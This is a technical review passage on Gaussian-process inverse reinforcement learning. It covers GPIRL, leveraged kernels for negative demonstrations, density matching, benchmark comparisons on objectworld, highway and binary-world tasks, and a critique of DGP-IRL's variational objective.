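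A demonstrator who deliberately seeks the worst option would pick C 87% of the time. With 100 choices by the expert, the large-sample standard error is 0.31 for the estimated gap between A and B, and 0.85 for the gap between B and C. With 50 choices by the expert and 50 by the contrary demonstrator, both standard errors are 0.40. The mixture therefore makes the estimated gap between the two better options slightly less accurate, but makes the estimated gap between the two worse options much more accurate.

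### A kernel for good and bad demonstrators

Lee and colleagues give each demonstrator a proficiency $l$ between −1 and +1. The expert has a proficiency of +1. A demonstrator with a proficiency of −1 pursues the expert's reward with its sign reversed, and so shows what not to do. Each demonstrator has a reward function of their own, which the kernel relates to everyone else's:

$$k(x_i,l_i,x_j,l_j) = \cos\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}|l_i-l_j|\right)k_{\text{SE}}(x_i,x_j),$$

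where $k_{\text{SE}}$ is GPIRL's ARD kernel. For two demonstrators with equal proficiency, the cosine is 1 and the ordinary kernel remains. Between +1 and −1 it is −1, so a high reward for one means an equally low reward for the other. Between +1 and 0 it is 0, and the two reward functions are unrelated.

The cosine factor comes from Choi, Lee and Oh, in *Robust Learning from Demonstration Using Leveraged Gaussian Processes and Sparse-Constrained Optimization*. An earlier version of the kernel used $1-|l_i-l_j|$, which has a kink where the proficiencies are equal, whereas the cosine is smooth and so allows gradient methods to adjust the proficiencies. A valid kernel must never imply a negative variance, and their proof of this uses Fourier transforms. A trigonometric identity gives a shorter argument and shows what the model assumes. Because $\cos(a-b)=\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b$, the kernel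 is the covariance of

$$r_l(x) = \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi l}{2}\right)r(x) + \cos\left(\tfrac{\pi l}{2}\right)h(x),$$

where $r$ is the expert's reward and $h$ is an independent GP with the same kernel. A demonstrator with a proficiency of 0.5 pursues an equal blend of the expert's goal and an unrelated one.

The fitting procedure simplifies this further. Lee and colleagues keep GPIRL's deterministic approximation and learn inducing rewards for the expert only. The unrelated part $h$ then has a mean of zero and drops out, which leaves

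$$r_l(x) = \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi l}{2}\right)r(x).$$

The half-proficient demonstrator now has the expert's reward multiplied by 0.71. Under the maximum-entropy model, smaller rewards mean less consistent choices. If the expert picks the better of two options 88% of the time, this demonstrator picks it 80% of the time. The approximation therefore treats a demonstrator with partly different goals as one who pursues the expert's goals less consistently. At a proficiency of 0, the reward is zero everywhere, so the modelled behaviour is random and the demonstrations have no effect on the fit.

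The rest is the same as in GPIRL. The objective sums the log likelihood of each demonstration under its demonstrator's reward, then adds the same GP term, trace prior and sparsity penalty. Each distinct proficiency requires its own solution of the soft Bellman equations. Lee and colleagues used only proficiencies of +1 and −1 in their experiments, which is equivalent to running GPIRL's likelihood on $r$ for the good demonstrations and on $-r$ for the bad ones.

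### Results on the objectworld

Lee and colleagues compared GPIRL with the leveraged method on a 32 by 32 objectworld with two colours and 128 yes-or-no features. The true reward was 1 for cells near both relevant colours, −2 for cells near only the first, and 0 elsewhere. Both methods received the same number of demonstrations, but GPIRL received only good ones, while 10%, 30% or 50% of those given to the leveraged method were negative. The scores are expected value differences averaged over eight runs, and lower scores are better.

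| Demonstrations | GPIRL | Leveraged, 10% negative | Leveraged, 30% negative | Leveraged, 50% negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 320 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 640 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

With 10% or 30% negative demonstrations, the leveraged method beat GPIRL with every number of demonstrations up to 320. It did better with 160 mixed demonstrations than GPIRL did with 320 good ones. With 50% negative demonstrations, it lost to GPIRL at four of the seven sizes. The averages are noisy, since the one for 50% rises from 0.17 to 0.43 when demonstrations double from 40 to 80. Lee and colleagues give no standard errors. All of these differences are small compared with the scores of the linear maximum-entropy method,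 which stayed between 13.5 and 18.3.

So a modest share of negative demonstrations probably helps, but we can't tell how much from these eight runs. The conditions were also favourable, because the negative demonstrations came from a policy that was optimal for the reversed reward, exactly as the model assumes. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues report no transfer test, where knowing how bad the bad states are should help most.

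Negative demonstrations also helped two older margin-based methods. With 640 demonstrations, maximum margin planning's score improved from 32.6 with only good demonstrations to about 17 with a mixture of good and negative ones. This was a larger absolute improvement than GPIRL's, but maximum margin planning still performed much worse than GPIRL.

### Failures are not reversed successes

People seldom try to do as badly as possible. A driver who scrapes a wall while parking did most of the manoeuvre correctly, but a model that reverses the reward would treat the correct part as evidence that it was bad. Lee and colleagues recognise that failed demonstrations can contain desirable behaviour, and instead ask for demonstrations of what not to do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* uses the failed attempts themselves and looks for a policy that differs from them as much as possible.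 It points out that failure is often easier to demonstrate than success, and a non-expert with a safe simulator can show many ways of failing.

In a study with 24 participants, Kalinowska, Prabhakar and colleagues (*Ergodic imitation*, 2021) found that a mixture of positive and negative demonstrations consistently captured more about a task than the same amount of positive ones. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, negative demonstrations alone were enough to learn the skill. Their method compares how much time trajectories spend in different regions and does not use a GP, so the result supports including negative demonstrations more than it supports the leveraged kernel.

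A more recent approach does not assume that a bad demonstrator maximises anything. LEOPARD, from *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), ranks positive demonstrations above the learning agent's own trajectories and negative ones below them. Ranking negative demonstrations below the agent's trajectories can fail early in training, when the agent may be just as bad. For a task with a cliff, the paper therefore ranked the positive demonstrations directly above the negative ones.

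The model also needs values for the proficiencies, which Choi, Lee and Oh estimate from the data by maximising the evidence, with a penalty that keeps most of them at +1. Their later *Robust Learning from Demonstrations with Mixed Qualities Using Leveraged Gaussian Processes* (2019) extends this to unlabelled demonstrations from people of different skill. Both papers learn policies directly, so the GP's output is an observed action. Estimating proficiencies along with an unobserved reward would be harder, because reversing the sign of the reward and of every proficiency leaves the likelihood unchanged. One could then distinguish experts from saboteurs only by assuming that most demonstrators are competent.

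### Track driving

The leveraged method has no published driving scores, though Oh's slides show it learning to drive on a track from examples of what to do and what not to do. The group's measured driving results are for a different kernel method, which Choi, Lee and colleagues (2016) tested against GPIRL in *Density Matching Reward Learning*. This method uses only good demonstrations, but its default for unvisited states is very different.

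Density matching estimates how often the expert visits each state-action pair, then finds the smooth reward function with the highest average over those visits, without ever solving an MDP. The result is close to a smoothed map of where the expert went. In the simplest version, with a single smoothness penalty, every kernel weight is positive, so the reward is positive near the demonstrations and falls to zero away from them. Unfamiliar states therefore always get the lowest reward, whereas GPIRL gives them an average one. The method borrows the cosine factor to give more weight to the later steps of a demonstration, because the early steps depend on where the recording started.

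Human drivers demonstrated three styles on a straight three-lane road, with 30 episodes for each. A controller that replans as it drives then used each learned reward. These were the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

| Style | Density matching | GPIRL | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 23.3% | 20% |
| Fast | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Tailgating | 0% | 78.3% | 12.5% |

Density matching also had the fewest collisions on a five-lane track with more traffic. Choi and colleagues explain GPIRL's result for tailgating by saying that its car hit the one in front while trying to drive behind it. (The tailgating percentages for GPIRL and maximum entropy do not correspond to whole numbers out of 30 runs, so the number of runs must have been different there.)

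The pessimistic default may explain part of the gap, since a car that keeps to familiar situations has few chances to crash. But the comparison also put GPIRL at a disadvantage. To solve the MDP, Choi and colleagues divided the road into only 240 states, with three positions along one axis, ten along the other and eight headings. A grid this coarse could make it hard to distinguish following closely from colliding.

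Density matching is also closer to copying the expert than to inferring a goal. If the expert crosses a long white passage to reach a green cell, density matching assigns the white cells a positive reward because the expert visited them. GPIRL can explain the same path with a reward for the green cell alone, so its reward is more likely to remain correct when the passage is gone.

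## How well did it recover rewards in experiments?

Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL in two simulated worlds, a grid of coloured objects and a highway. They chose tasks to be hard for linear rewards, and GPIRL did better on them than every method they compared it with.

### A grid of coloured objects

The objectworld, the grid from the discussion of kernels, has 32 by 32 cells in the main tests and objects at random positions. The agent can step in four directions or stay, but 30% of its actions don't have the intended effect. Every object has an inner and an outer colour, but only outer colours 1 and 2 affect the reward, and the rest are distractors. The reward is positive near both colours, negative near colour 1 alone and zero elsewhere.

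The features are either distances to the colours or yes-or-no features that compare those distances with cut-offs. With twelve inner and twelve outer colours, there are 24 distances or 768 yes-or-no features. The reward depends on only two of the distances, and two of the yes-or-no features are enough to compute it.

Each demonstration lasts eight steps and comes from an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model, mistakes included. One series of tests used two colours of each kind and between 4 and 128 demonstrations. Another used 32 demonstrations and between 2 and 12 colours. Levine and colleagues repeated each test in eight random worlds, and scored the learned reward both in its own world and in four new ones. (The poster by Levine and colleagues mentions ten new worlds.)

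With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards consistently led to policies as good as those for the true reward. Sixteen demonstrations contain 128 steps, so the expert had visited at most an eighth of the grid. The rewards also worked well in the new worlds, and adding distractor colours did little harm. GPIRL was about as accurate with distance features, for which it used the warped kernel, as with yes-or-no features.

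### Two different failures

Levine and colleagues plotted GPIRL's results against those of FIRL, the linear maximum-entropy method, and a variant of the linear method that pulls unhelpful weights towards zero. The same three researchers had introduced FIRL a year earlier in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also ran five other margin-based methods, which did consistently worse than the plotted ones.

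As in the police example, the linear method fails because being near colour 2 matters only for cells near colour 1, and a single weight cannot express that. If the rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and we fit a linear reward by least squares to the four combinations of near and far, the weight on colour 2 is 1 and the weight on colour 1 is zero. A robot with this reward heads for any object of colour 2, even one far from colour 1, where the true reward is zero. It also treats cells with negative reward like cells near neither colour. The variant with the extra penalty did better because it had fewer distractors to contend with, but its reward is still linear.

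FIRL can represent the right reward because it joins the given features with "and" to form new ones, but it assumes the expert is optimal. When the expert makes a mistake, FIRL fits a reward that makes the mistake the best action, which may require a special case for that part of the grid. Levine and colleagues show an example in which FIRL learned an overly complex reward that would have made the fallible expert optimal. GPIRL can treat the same action as an accident. If the model gives the action a probability of 5%, the log likelihood falls by 3, which may be less than the prior's penalty for a more complicated reward.

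FIRL probably has problems besides mistakes in the demonstrations. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2013) gave it optimal demonstrations in the objectworld, and their own method still beat it. They think this is mainly because FIRL is restricted to one constructed feature per state. In one example, FIRL needed 21 features and their method needed four.

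### Driving fast, except near the police

The highway has three lanes, and the other vehicles move at a constant speed. The agent can change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. Each other vehicle is a car or a motorcycle, and either civilian or police. The driver follows the rule from the police example, going as fast as possible except near police vehicles.

The features are the agent's speed and lane, and its distances to the nearest vehicle of each kind, ahead and behind. The distances ahead make up 16 features, one for each combination of four kinds of vehicle (car, motorcycle, civilian and police) and four positions (the same lane, the left, the right and any lane).

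With synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each and yes-or-no features, GPIRL did only modestly better than the older methods on the training highways but much better on new ones. Levine and colleagues conclude that the older methods had learned reasonable rewards from the wrong features. For example, if a civilian motorcycle drives beside the only police car, a penalty for speeding near motorcycles fits the demonstrations as well as a penalty for speeding near police, but it is wrong on other highways. When the features were continuous, linear methods struggled even on the training highways. Results were similar with a different rule, against driving at more than double the speed of traffic in the rightmost lane.

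Levine and colleagues then used between 2 and 16 demonstrations by people who were trying to follow the police rule. GPIRL again came closest to the intended behaviour, with scores similar to those from synthetic demonstrations. They took this as a sign that the maximum-entropy model describes human mistakes reasonably well. The result is fair evidence for people following an assigned rule in a simple simulator, but it may not extend to people pursuing their own goals. According to their poster, these scores were measured against the random policy for the true reward, so a score of zero would mean doing as well as a driver who makes occasional mistakes, not as well as possible.

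All of these scores measure behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) points out that drastically different rewards can produce very similar policies. Levine and colleagues' pictures of the learned rewards are more direct evidence. For each method, they colour the road by the learned reward for driving at top speed. GPIRL's picture shows the penalty near police vehicles, while the pictures for the linear method and FIRL do not show it accurately. This is a single example, but together with the transfer scores it is good evidence that GPIRL had learned the rule.

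### Conditions that favoured GPIRL

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they picked tasks to challenge linear methods. The results therefore show that GPIRL can learn an interaction between features, but they provide little evidence of how often real rewards contain one.

The synthetic experts also chose actions with exactly the probabilities that GPIRL's likelihood assumes. This gave GPIRL an advantage over FIRL. The linear maximum-entropy method had the same advantage, so comparing it with GPIRL is fair. Real experts may depart from the model, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites earlier findings that several kinds of wrong assumption about the demonstrator can cause errors in the inferred reward, some of them dramatic.

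Levine and colleagues also gave every method the true transition probabilities, so their tests did not expose GPIRL to errors caused by a wrong transition model. For example, an expert may stay two cells away from a region with negative rewards because a slip could push it in. A method that accounts for slips can explain the detour, but one that assumes every move succeeds has to attribute it to the reward, and may assign low values to harmless cells at the edge.

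The worlds were also small. If a highway state consists of a position, one of three lanes and one of four speeds, a highway 64 car-lengths long has 768 states, even fewer than the grid.

The transfer tests used new objectworlds that differed from the training world only in layout. The size, number of colours and chance of slipping were the same, so most distances in a new world would fall within the range found in the training world. A good transfer score is therefore evidence that the learner found the relevant colours, but it doesn't show what the learner would predict for unfamiliar feature values.

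Averages over eight repetitions are rough, but GPIRL's lead over the linear method is probably not due to chance, because Lee and colleagues later found a very large gap in eight runs of their own.

### What happened when others ran it

Other researchers have used GPIRL as a baseline for their own methods, often with the code that Levine and colleagues published. GPIRL did well in most of these comparisons, even though they can favour the new method because its inventors know best how to tune it.

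Choi and Kim's method, BNP-FIRL, builds the reward as a weighted sum of logical combinations of features, such as "near colour 1 and not near colour 2". It treats the number of combinations as unknown and samples from the posterior over combinations and weights. Choi and Kim tested it on ten objectworlds, each with ten transfer worlds, using demonstrations of 20 steps. GPIRL and BNP-FIRL performed about equally well when the expert was optimal, but BNP-FIRL did better when the expert took a random action 20% of the time.

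Random errors of this kind conflict with GPIRL's model, which assumes that the expert rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward. Under the model, an action whose soft Q-value is 10 below that of the best action is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen. But an expert who picks among five actions at random 20% of the time takes each wrong action 4% of the time, however much reward it loses. GPIRL can make such errors more probable only by shrinking the differences between rewards, which also makes the expert's good choices less probable.

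Choi and Kim conjecture that their likelihood is especially robust to noise. But like GPIRL's, it is an exponential of Q-values, so both make mistakes that lose a lot of reward rare. BNP-FIRL may instead have done better because it averages over many sampled rewards, while GPIRL uses a single best fit. BNP-FIRL's logical combinations of features also match the way the objectworld defines its reward, which may have helped. The experiment does not test these explanations separately.

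On the highway, with optimal demonstrations 200 steps long, GPIRL did slightly better than BNP-FIRL, and both learned rewards that looked much like the true one. BNP-FIRL has the advantage that a person can read its features. In the objectworld, its two main features were exactly the two conditions in the true reward. GPIRL's kernel weights would at best identify the two colours, without showing how they combine.

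Choi and Kim's last experiment used GPS records of 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, on a network of 20,531 road segments. BNP-FIRL predicted 48.7% of the route by distance, compared with 42.8% for the linear maximum-entropy method and 32.9% for the shortest path. They left GPIRL out because every destination creates a different MDP, and adapting GPIRL to share one reward across all of them was not straightforward. It could be done by adding the log likelihoods from the different MDPs, but the soft Bellman equations would have to be solved separately for each destination.

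Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the GP with a neural network and kept the maximum-entropy likelihood. Their objectworld demonstrations came from an optimal policy with 30% random actions. GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. Both handled distractors well, though the network overfitted slightly more as the number of distractors grew. GPIRL can therefore tolerate errors that do not follow its model, although BNP-FIRL handled such errors better in Choi and Kim's test.

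Wulfmeier and colleagues object to GPIRL mainly because of its computation time. GPIRL takes longer to compute a reward as the number of inducing points grows, and complicated rewards need many of them. The time a neural network takes to compute a reward doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, which is an advantage for a robot that keeps collecting data. But training their network still requires solving an MDP at every step, as training GPIRL does.

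*Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the most favourable rerun, comparing GPIRL with the paper's own kernel method and a linear method. GPIRL lost the least value at every state-space size and number of demonstrations tested. The paper's own method was typically about 5% behind, and the linear method came last. The result is more convincing because it favoured GPIRL over the method the paper was proposing, although this test also used a reward designed to be nonlinear.

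GPIRL did less well in other experiments. Jin and colleagues ran GPIRL using the 2011 software on the objectworld and on a highway of 32 car-lengths, and their deep GP beat it on both. In Choi and colleagues' driving tests, described earlier, GPIRL's car often crashed, though the coarse grid may be part of the reason.

### The objectworld is not one benchmark

The name covers several different rewards. The table lists the rewards for cells near both relevant colours, near only one, and elsewhere, and the distances that count as near.

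| Source | Rewards | Distances | GPIRL's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | positive, negative, 0 | 3 and 2 | As good as the true reward from 16 demonstrations |
| Choi and Kim | 1, −2, 0 | under 3 and under 2 | Level with BNP-FIRL, or behind it with a noisy expert |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | positive, negative, 0 | 3 and 2 | Ahead with few demonstrations, level with many |
| Jin and colleagues | 1, −1, 0 | 3 and 1 | Behind the deep GP, ahead of linear methods |
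| Lee and colleagues | 1, −2, 0 | under 3 and under 2 | Far ahead of the linear method, often behind the leveraged method |

Even Lee and colleagues use a penalty of −1 in an introductory example, while the slides by Oh give −2 for the experiments.

These differences change the scores. Suppose moves always succeed, $\gamma = 0.9$, and a robot stays forever on a cell with a negative reward when it could have stayed on one with a positive reward. It loses $2/0.1 = 20$ in discounted reward if the rewards are 1 and −1, but $3/0.1 = 30$ if they are 1 and −2. Shorter distances also make the good cells harder to find, since 13 cells lie within a distance of 2 from an object, counting its own cell, but only five lie within a distance of 1. Scores can therefore be meaningfully compared only within the same experiment, not between papers.

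### Benchmarks since then

The objectworld has remained in use partly because its rewards are easy to visualize. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it because a heat map can show the learned reward at each stage of fitting. The paper lists the more typical tests of the time as balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and controlling simulated bodies in the physics engine MuJoCo. Bajgar and colleagues (2026), who also put a GP prior on the reward, include Atari games in their experiments. Oh's slides still use the objectworld to explain GPIRL, and list nine methods for comparison there.

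The original GPIRL algorithm can handle the car in the valley if a user divides the car's position and velocity into cells, as Qiao and Beling did for their own method. It can't handle simulated bodies or robot arms with many joints, because a grid over their states would have far too many cells.

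## What if the given features hide the structure of the reward?

The binary world is a grid whose cells are randomly blue or red. Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced it to test rewards that depend on many features at once. Each state has nine features, the colours of the cells in the 3 by 3 block centred on it. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, −1 if five are blue, and 0 otherwise.

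Turning one red cell blue can change the reward from +1 to −1. Yet two blocks that both earn +1 may have no blue cell in common and so differ in eight of their nine cells. With a relevance weight of 0.5 on every feature, the ARD kernel gives the pair with opposite rewards a similarity of $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$ and the pair with equal rewards a similarity of $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. Learning that one block is good therefore raises the predicted reward for some bad blocks much more than for some equally good ones. ARD usually helps by ignoring irrelevant features, but here all nine matter equally.

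More data does not help while the weights stay at 0.5. There are $2^9 = 512$ possible blocks. Suppose a GP with these weights were given the exact rewards of all but one, a block with four blue cells. It would predict −87 for that block, whose true reward is +1. Of the nine blocks that differ from it in a single cell, five earn −1 and four earn 0, and a smooth function that passes through all the known values has to swing far below zero at the missing one.

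The fit can avoid this by raising the weights. With equal weights and all 512 rewards known, the evidence is highest when the weights are so large that every block is unrelated to every other. The GP is then a lookup table that predicts zero for any block it has not learned. This matches what Wulfmeier and colleagues saw. GPIRL recovered the right reward for some of the blocks in the demonstrations but was inaccurate for new ones, and it needed many more demonstrations to cover the possible combinations.

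Allowing interactions between a few features would not be enough either. Over the 512 blocks, a linear reward can explain about 5% of the variance of the true reward, and a reward with every interaction of up to three features can explain 15%. About half of the variance comes from the nine-way interaction, which depends only on whether the number of blue cells is odd or even. BNP-FIRL, the method that builds logical combinations of features, also did badly. A combination has to specify the colours of all nine cells to pick out a block with a reward of +1 or −1.

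Adding the number of blue cells as a feature would solve the problem. The reward is a simple function of that number, with a peak at four and a trough at five. The number is also easy to learn from the colours, because changing one cell changes it by only one. Given the other 511 counts, the GP that predicted −87 for the missing block's reward would predict that block's count almost perfectly. So a smooth GP can learn the count from the colours, and another GP can learn the reward from the count, even though a single GP cannot learn the reward from the colours.

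### One Gaussian process feeding another

Jin and colleagues built their method, DGP-IRL, on this idea. It uses a deep Gaussian process, in which the outputs of one GP are the inputs of the next. One GP, the feature layer, turns the given features into a few latent features, which the method has to infer because they aren't measured. Another GP, the reward layer, turns these into a reward.

The model describes how the demonstrations came about in four steps, for $n$ states with given features $X$ and $M$ latent features:

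1. For each latent feature $m$, draw a function from a GP over the given features and evaluate it at every state. Call the values $b_m$.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise of variance $1/\lambda$ to get the noisy values $h_m$.
3. Draw the reward $r$ from another GP, whose kernel compares states by their noisy latent features.
4. Let the expert act on that reward according to the maximum-entropy likelihood.

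Writing $B$ and $H$ for all the $b_m$ and $h_m$ together, the joint probability is

$$P(\mathcal{D},r,H,B\,|\,X) = P(\mathcal{D}|r)\;p(r|H)\;p(H|B)\;p(B|X).$$

In the binary world, one latent feature that equals the count is enough. If the reward layer has a length-scale of half a cell, any two blocks with four blue cells have a similarity of 1, however different they look. A block with four blue cells and a block with five have a similarity of 0.14, so the similarities are now in the right order.

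GPIRL's warped kernel already had a restricted feature layer, which passed each feature through a sigmoid with one adjustable step. A GP can learn a curve with several steps, and it can also combine features, as the count does.

### Inducing points in both layers

Each layer has its own inducing points. The feature layer has latent values $v_m$ at points $W$ in the space of given features, and the reward layer has rewards $u$ at points $Z$ in the latent space. With $A = K_{XW}K_{WW}^{-1}$, the feature layer gives the states' latent values a mean of $A v_m$ and a covariance of

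$$\Sigma_B = K_{XX} - K_{XW}K_{WW}^{-1}K_{WX}.$$

The reward layer uses GPIRL's deterministic approximation, so the rewards equal $K_{HZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}u$ exactly.

Fitting the model by its evidence would require averaging over $B$, $H$, $V$ and $u$, where $V$ collects all the $v_m$. In deep GP regression with squared-exponential kernels, the averages of the kernel over Gaussian latent values have closed forms. They are no help here, because the reward then passes through the soft Bellman equations. Jin and colleagues therefore use a variational approximation with the distributions

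$$q(u) = \delta(u-\tilde u), \qquad q(h_m) = \delta(h_m - A\tilde v_m), \qquad q(v_m) = \mathcal{N}(\tilde v_m,\,G_m).$$

Here $\delta$ is a point mass, a distribution that puts all its probability on one value. The inducing rewards and the states' latent features therefore have single values, and only the latent values at the inducing points have a spread, described by the matrix $G_m$. The noise-free values $B$ keep their distribution from the feature layer.

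The method then maximises

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \log P(\mathcal{D}|\tilde r) + \log \mathcal{N}(\tilde u\,|\,0,K_{ZZ}) - \sum_m \mathrm{KL}\big(q(v_m)\,\|\,p(v_m)\big)\\ &- \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_m \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_B + A\,G_m A^\top\big) + \frac{nM}{2}\log\frac{\lambda}{2\pi},\end{aligned}$$

where $\tilde r = K_{\tilde H Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}\tilde u$ and $\tilde H$ holds the latent values $A\tilde v_m$.

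- The log likelihood scores how well the reward explains the demonstrations. Computing it takes one solution of the soft Bellman equations, as in GPIRL.
- The log density of $\tilde u$ is GPIRL's GP term, now in the latent space. It favours similar rewards at similar latent points.
- The KL term measures how far the latent values at the inducing points have moved from the feature layer's prior, and so penalises a complicated map from given features to latent ones.
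- The trace is the total variance of the latent values around their means. It comes from averaging the squared gap between $h_m$ and $b_m$.
- The last term is the normalising constant of the noise, which matters if the fit also learns $\lambda$.

As in GPIRL, the gradient starts from the gap between observed and expected visits. The chain rule carries it through the reward layer to the inducing rewards and the latent values, then through the feature layer to $\tilde v_m$ and the kernel settings. If the expert avoids a block that is currently close to the good blocks in the latent space, fitting can lower the reward in that region or move the block away.

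The model can predict rewards in a new environment with features $X_*$ without further inference. The feature layer computes latent values $K_{*W}K_{WW}^{-1}\tilde v_m$, and the reward layer then computes rewards from them using its own inducing points.

These predictions differ from GPIRL's in unfamiliar states. A state far from all the points in $W$ gets latent values close to zero, the prior mean of the feature layer, so its reward is close to the one the reward layer assigns to the origin of the latent space. If good blocks lie there, the unfamiliar state gets a high reward, whereas GPIRL would predict about zero.

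### Does the lower bound survive?

A variational objective is normally safe to maximise because it lies below the log evidence. The gap between them is the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one, which can't be negative. The complete objective includes the entropy of every approximating distribution, and a point mass over a continuous value has an entropy of minus infinity. The full bound for DGP-IRL is therefore minus infinity, which is valid but uninformative. The finite expression above omits the entropies of $q(u)$ and $q(h_m)$, and it isn't a lower bound.

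We can prove this by changing units. Suppose we measure the latent features in units twice as large, so that all their values halve. To keep the model the same, we halve the standard deviations of the feature layer and of the noise, and quadruple the reward layer's relevance weights. The distribution over rewards and the evidence are unchanged. But $\lambda$ has quadrupled, so the last term of $\mathcal{L}$ rises by $\log 2$ for every state and every latent feature, or by about 100 in total with 144 states and one latent feature. Repeating the change raises $\mathcal{L}$ without limit, while the log evidence can never exceed zero, because it is the log of a probability of discrete actions.

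If each point mass on a latent value were a narrow Gaussian, halving its width would lower its entropy by exactly $\log 2$, which would cancel the gain. The term for $\tilde u$ has a similar flaw because it is the height of a density, as in GPIRL, and grows without limit as the reward layer's kernel matrix becomes singular.

Other work has reached the same conclusion about point masses. Wolinski, Charpiat and Ollivier (2020), in *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference*, treat them as a degenerate case in which the variational objective reduces to MAP estimation plus an infinite constant. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls variational inference with point masses ill-defined, and shows that Gaussians lead to the MAP estimate as their width shrinks to zero. *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based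 ELBOs* (2023) describes a practical problem in sparse coding, which represents data as combinations of a few learned patterns. When the codes are MAP estimates, the entries of the pattern matrix tend to grow to infinity through much the same change of units, and users have to correct them by hand.

The infinite constant is harmless as long as the scale of the latent space, the noise level and the kernels stay fixed, because the search over $\tilde u$ and $\tilde v_m$ is then an ordinary penalised fit. But $\mathcal{L}$ is unreliable for choosing among settings, such as the number of latent features. For example, if $\lambda = 100$, adding a latent feature that has the same value in all 144 states raises $\mathcal{L}$ by about 194, even though the feature cannot affect the reward. To choose the number of latent features, it is better to compare the models on demonstrations left out of the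 fit.

### How much uncertainty is left?

Jin and colleagues describe their inference as an approximate Bayesian treatment of the feature space that guards against overfitting. The only distribution in it with any spread is $q(v_m)$, and its covariance $G_m$ does not appear in the likelihood, because the states' latent features are point masses at the mean. For given kernel settings, setting the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ to zero gives the best value directly:

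$$G_m^{-1} = K_{WW}^{-1} + \lambda A^\top A.$$

This formula does not depend on the demonstrations. Suppose a block occurs in ten states, and a feature layer with unit variance treats it as unrelated to the other blocks. With $\lambda = 100$, the block's latent value has a variance of $1/1{,}001$, or about 0.001, whether the expert went to those ten states constantly or never. So $G_m$ reflects how many states there are and where they lie in feature space, but not how much the expert's behaviour has revealed.

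The Gaussian still has a use as a regulariser. With the best $G_m$, the KL and trace terms include a penalty of

$$-\tfrac12\log\big|I + \lambda K_{WW}A^\top A\big|$$

per latent feature. It is larger when the kernel lets the latent values vary independently from state to state, so it favours simple maps. It also never rises above zero, whereas the corresponding determinant term in GPIRL can go to infinity. The claim about overfitting is therefore partly justified for the feature layer. The reward layer has no such protection.

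When DGP-IRL predicts a reward, it ignores even the variance it has. Suppose the true posterior for a block's latent count had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the reward layer had learned the correct rewards at every whole number with a length-scale of 0.5. DGP-IRL would predict a reward of +1. Averaging over the latent count would give about 0.49, because there is a 16% chance that the count is above 4.5, where the predicted reward is negative. A planner using DGP-IRL's prediction would therefore wrongly prefer this block to one with a certain reward of 0.7. DGP-IRL also omits the true posterior's uncertainty about $u$ and about the reward between the inducing points.

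As with GPIRL, sampling would keep more of this uncertainty, but it would require solving the soft Bellman equations for each sample. That would be feasible on a small grid, so the point masses there are more a convenience than a necessity.

### Results on three benchmarks

Jin and colleagues compared DGP-IRL with GPIRL and older methods on the objectworld, the binary world and the highway. They scored the learned rewards by expected value difference, both in the training worlds and in new ones. DGP-IRL did best on all three.

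A hidden feature matters most in the binary world, especially in transfer. The published code, *dgp irl*, includes an example with a 12 by 12 grid. If we treat the 144 blocks in such a grid as independent random draws, it contains about 126 of the 512 possible blocks, so about three quarters of the cells in a new grid have a block that never occurred in training. A lookup table is useless for those cells, so a method needs something like the count to do well in new binary worlds. This result is therefore the best evidence that the feature layer learns a useful representation.

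The "few demonstrations" mentioned in the abstract can still provide a fair amount of data. The example in the code uses eight demonstrations, but each is 144 steps long, so the learner observes 1,152 actions in a world of 144 cells, an average of eight per cell.

The objectworld's reward depends on thresholds in two distances, a structure that the warped kernel was designed for. A feature layer can learn such thresholds without a built-in sigmoid. Which kernel the GPIRL baseline used determines how much of DGP-IRL's lead over it on continuous features comes from extra depth and how much from having any warp at all.

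The highway result is harder to explain by hidden features, because the rule about speeding near police is an interaction between two given features, which the ARD kernel can represent. The deep GP's advantage there may come from sharper thresholds in the distance to the police, or from the feature layer's penalty on complicated maps. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

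It is also unclear whether the binary world needs a deep model. The hidden feature is a sum, and a single GP can find sums if its kernel has a full matrix of weights instead of a diagonal one, an option Cai mentions. If every entry of the matrix is 4, the similarity of two blocks depends only on their counts of blue cells. It is 1 for equal counts and 0.14 for counts that differ by one, the same as in the deep model with a length-scale of half a cell. For nine features, the full matrix has 45 free entries, which is manageable. A benchmark with a nonlinear hidden feature, such as the number of blue cells that touch another blue cell, would better test the feature layer.

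### Neural-network rewards

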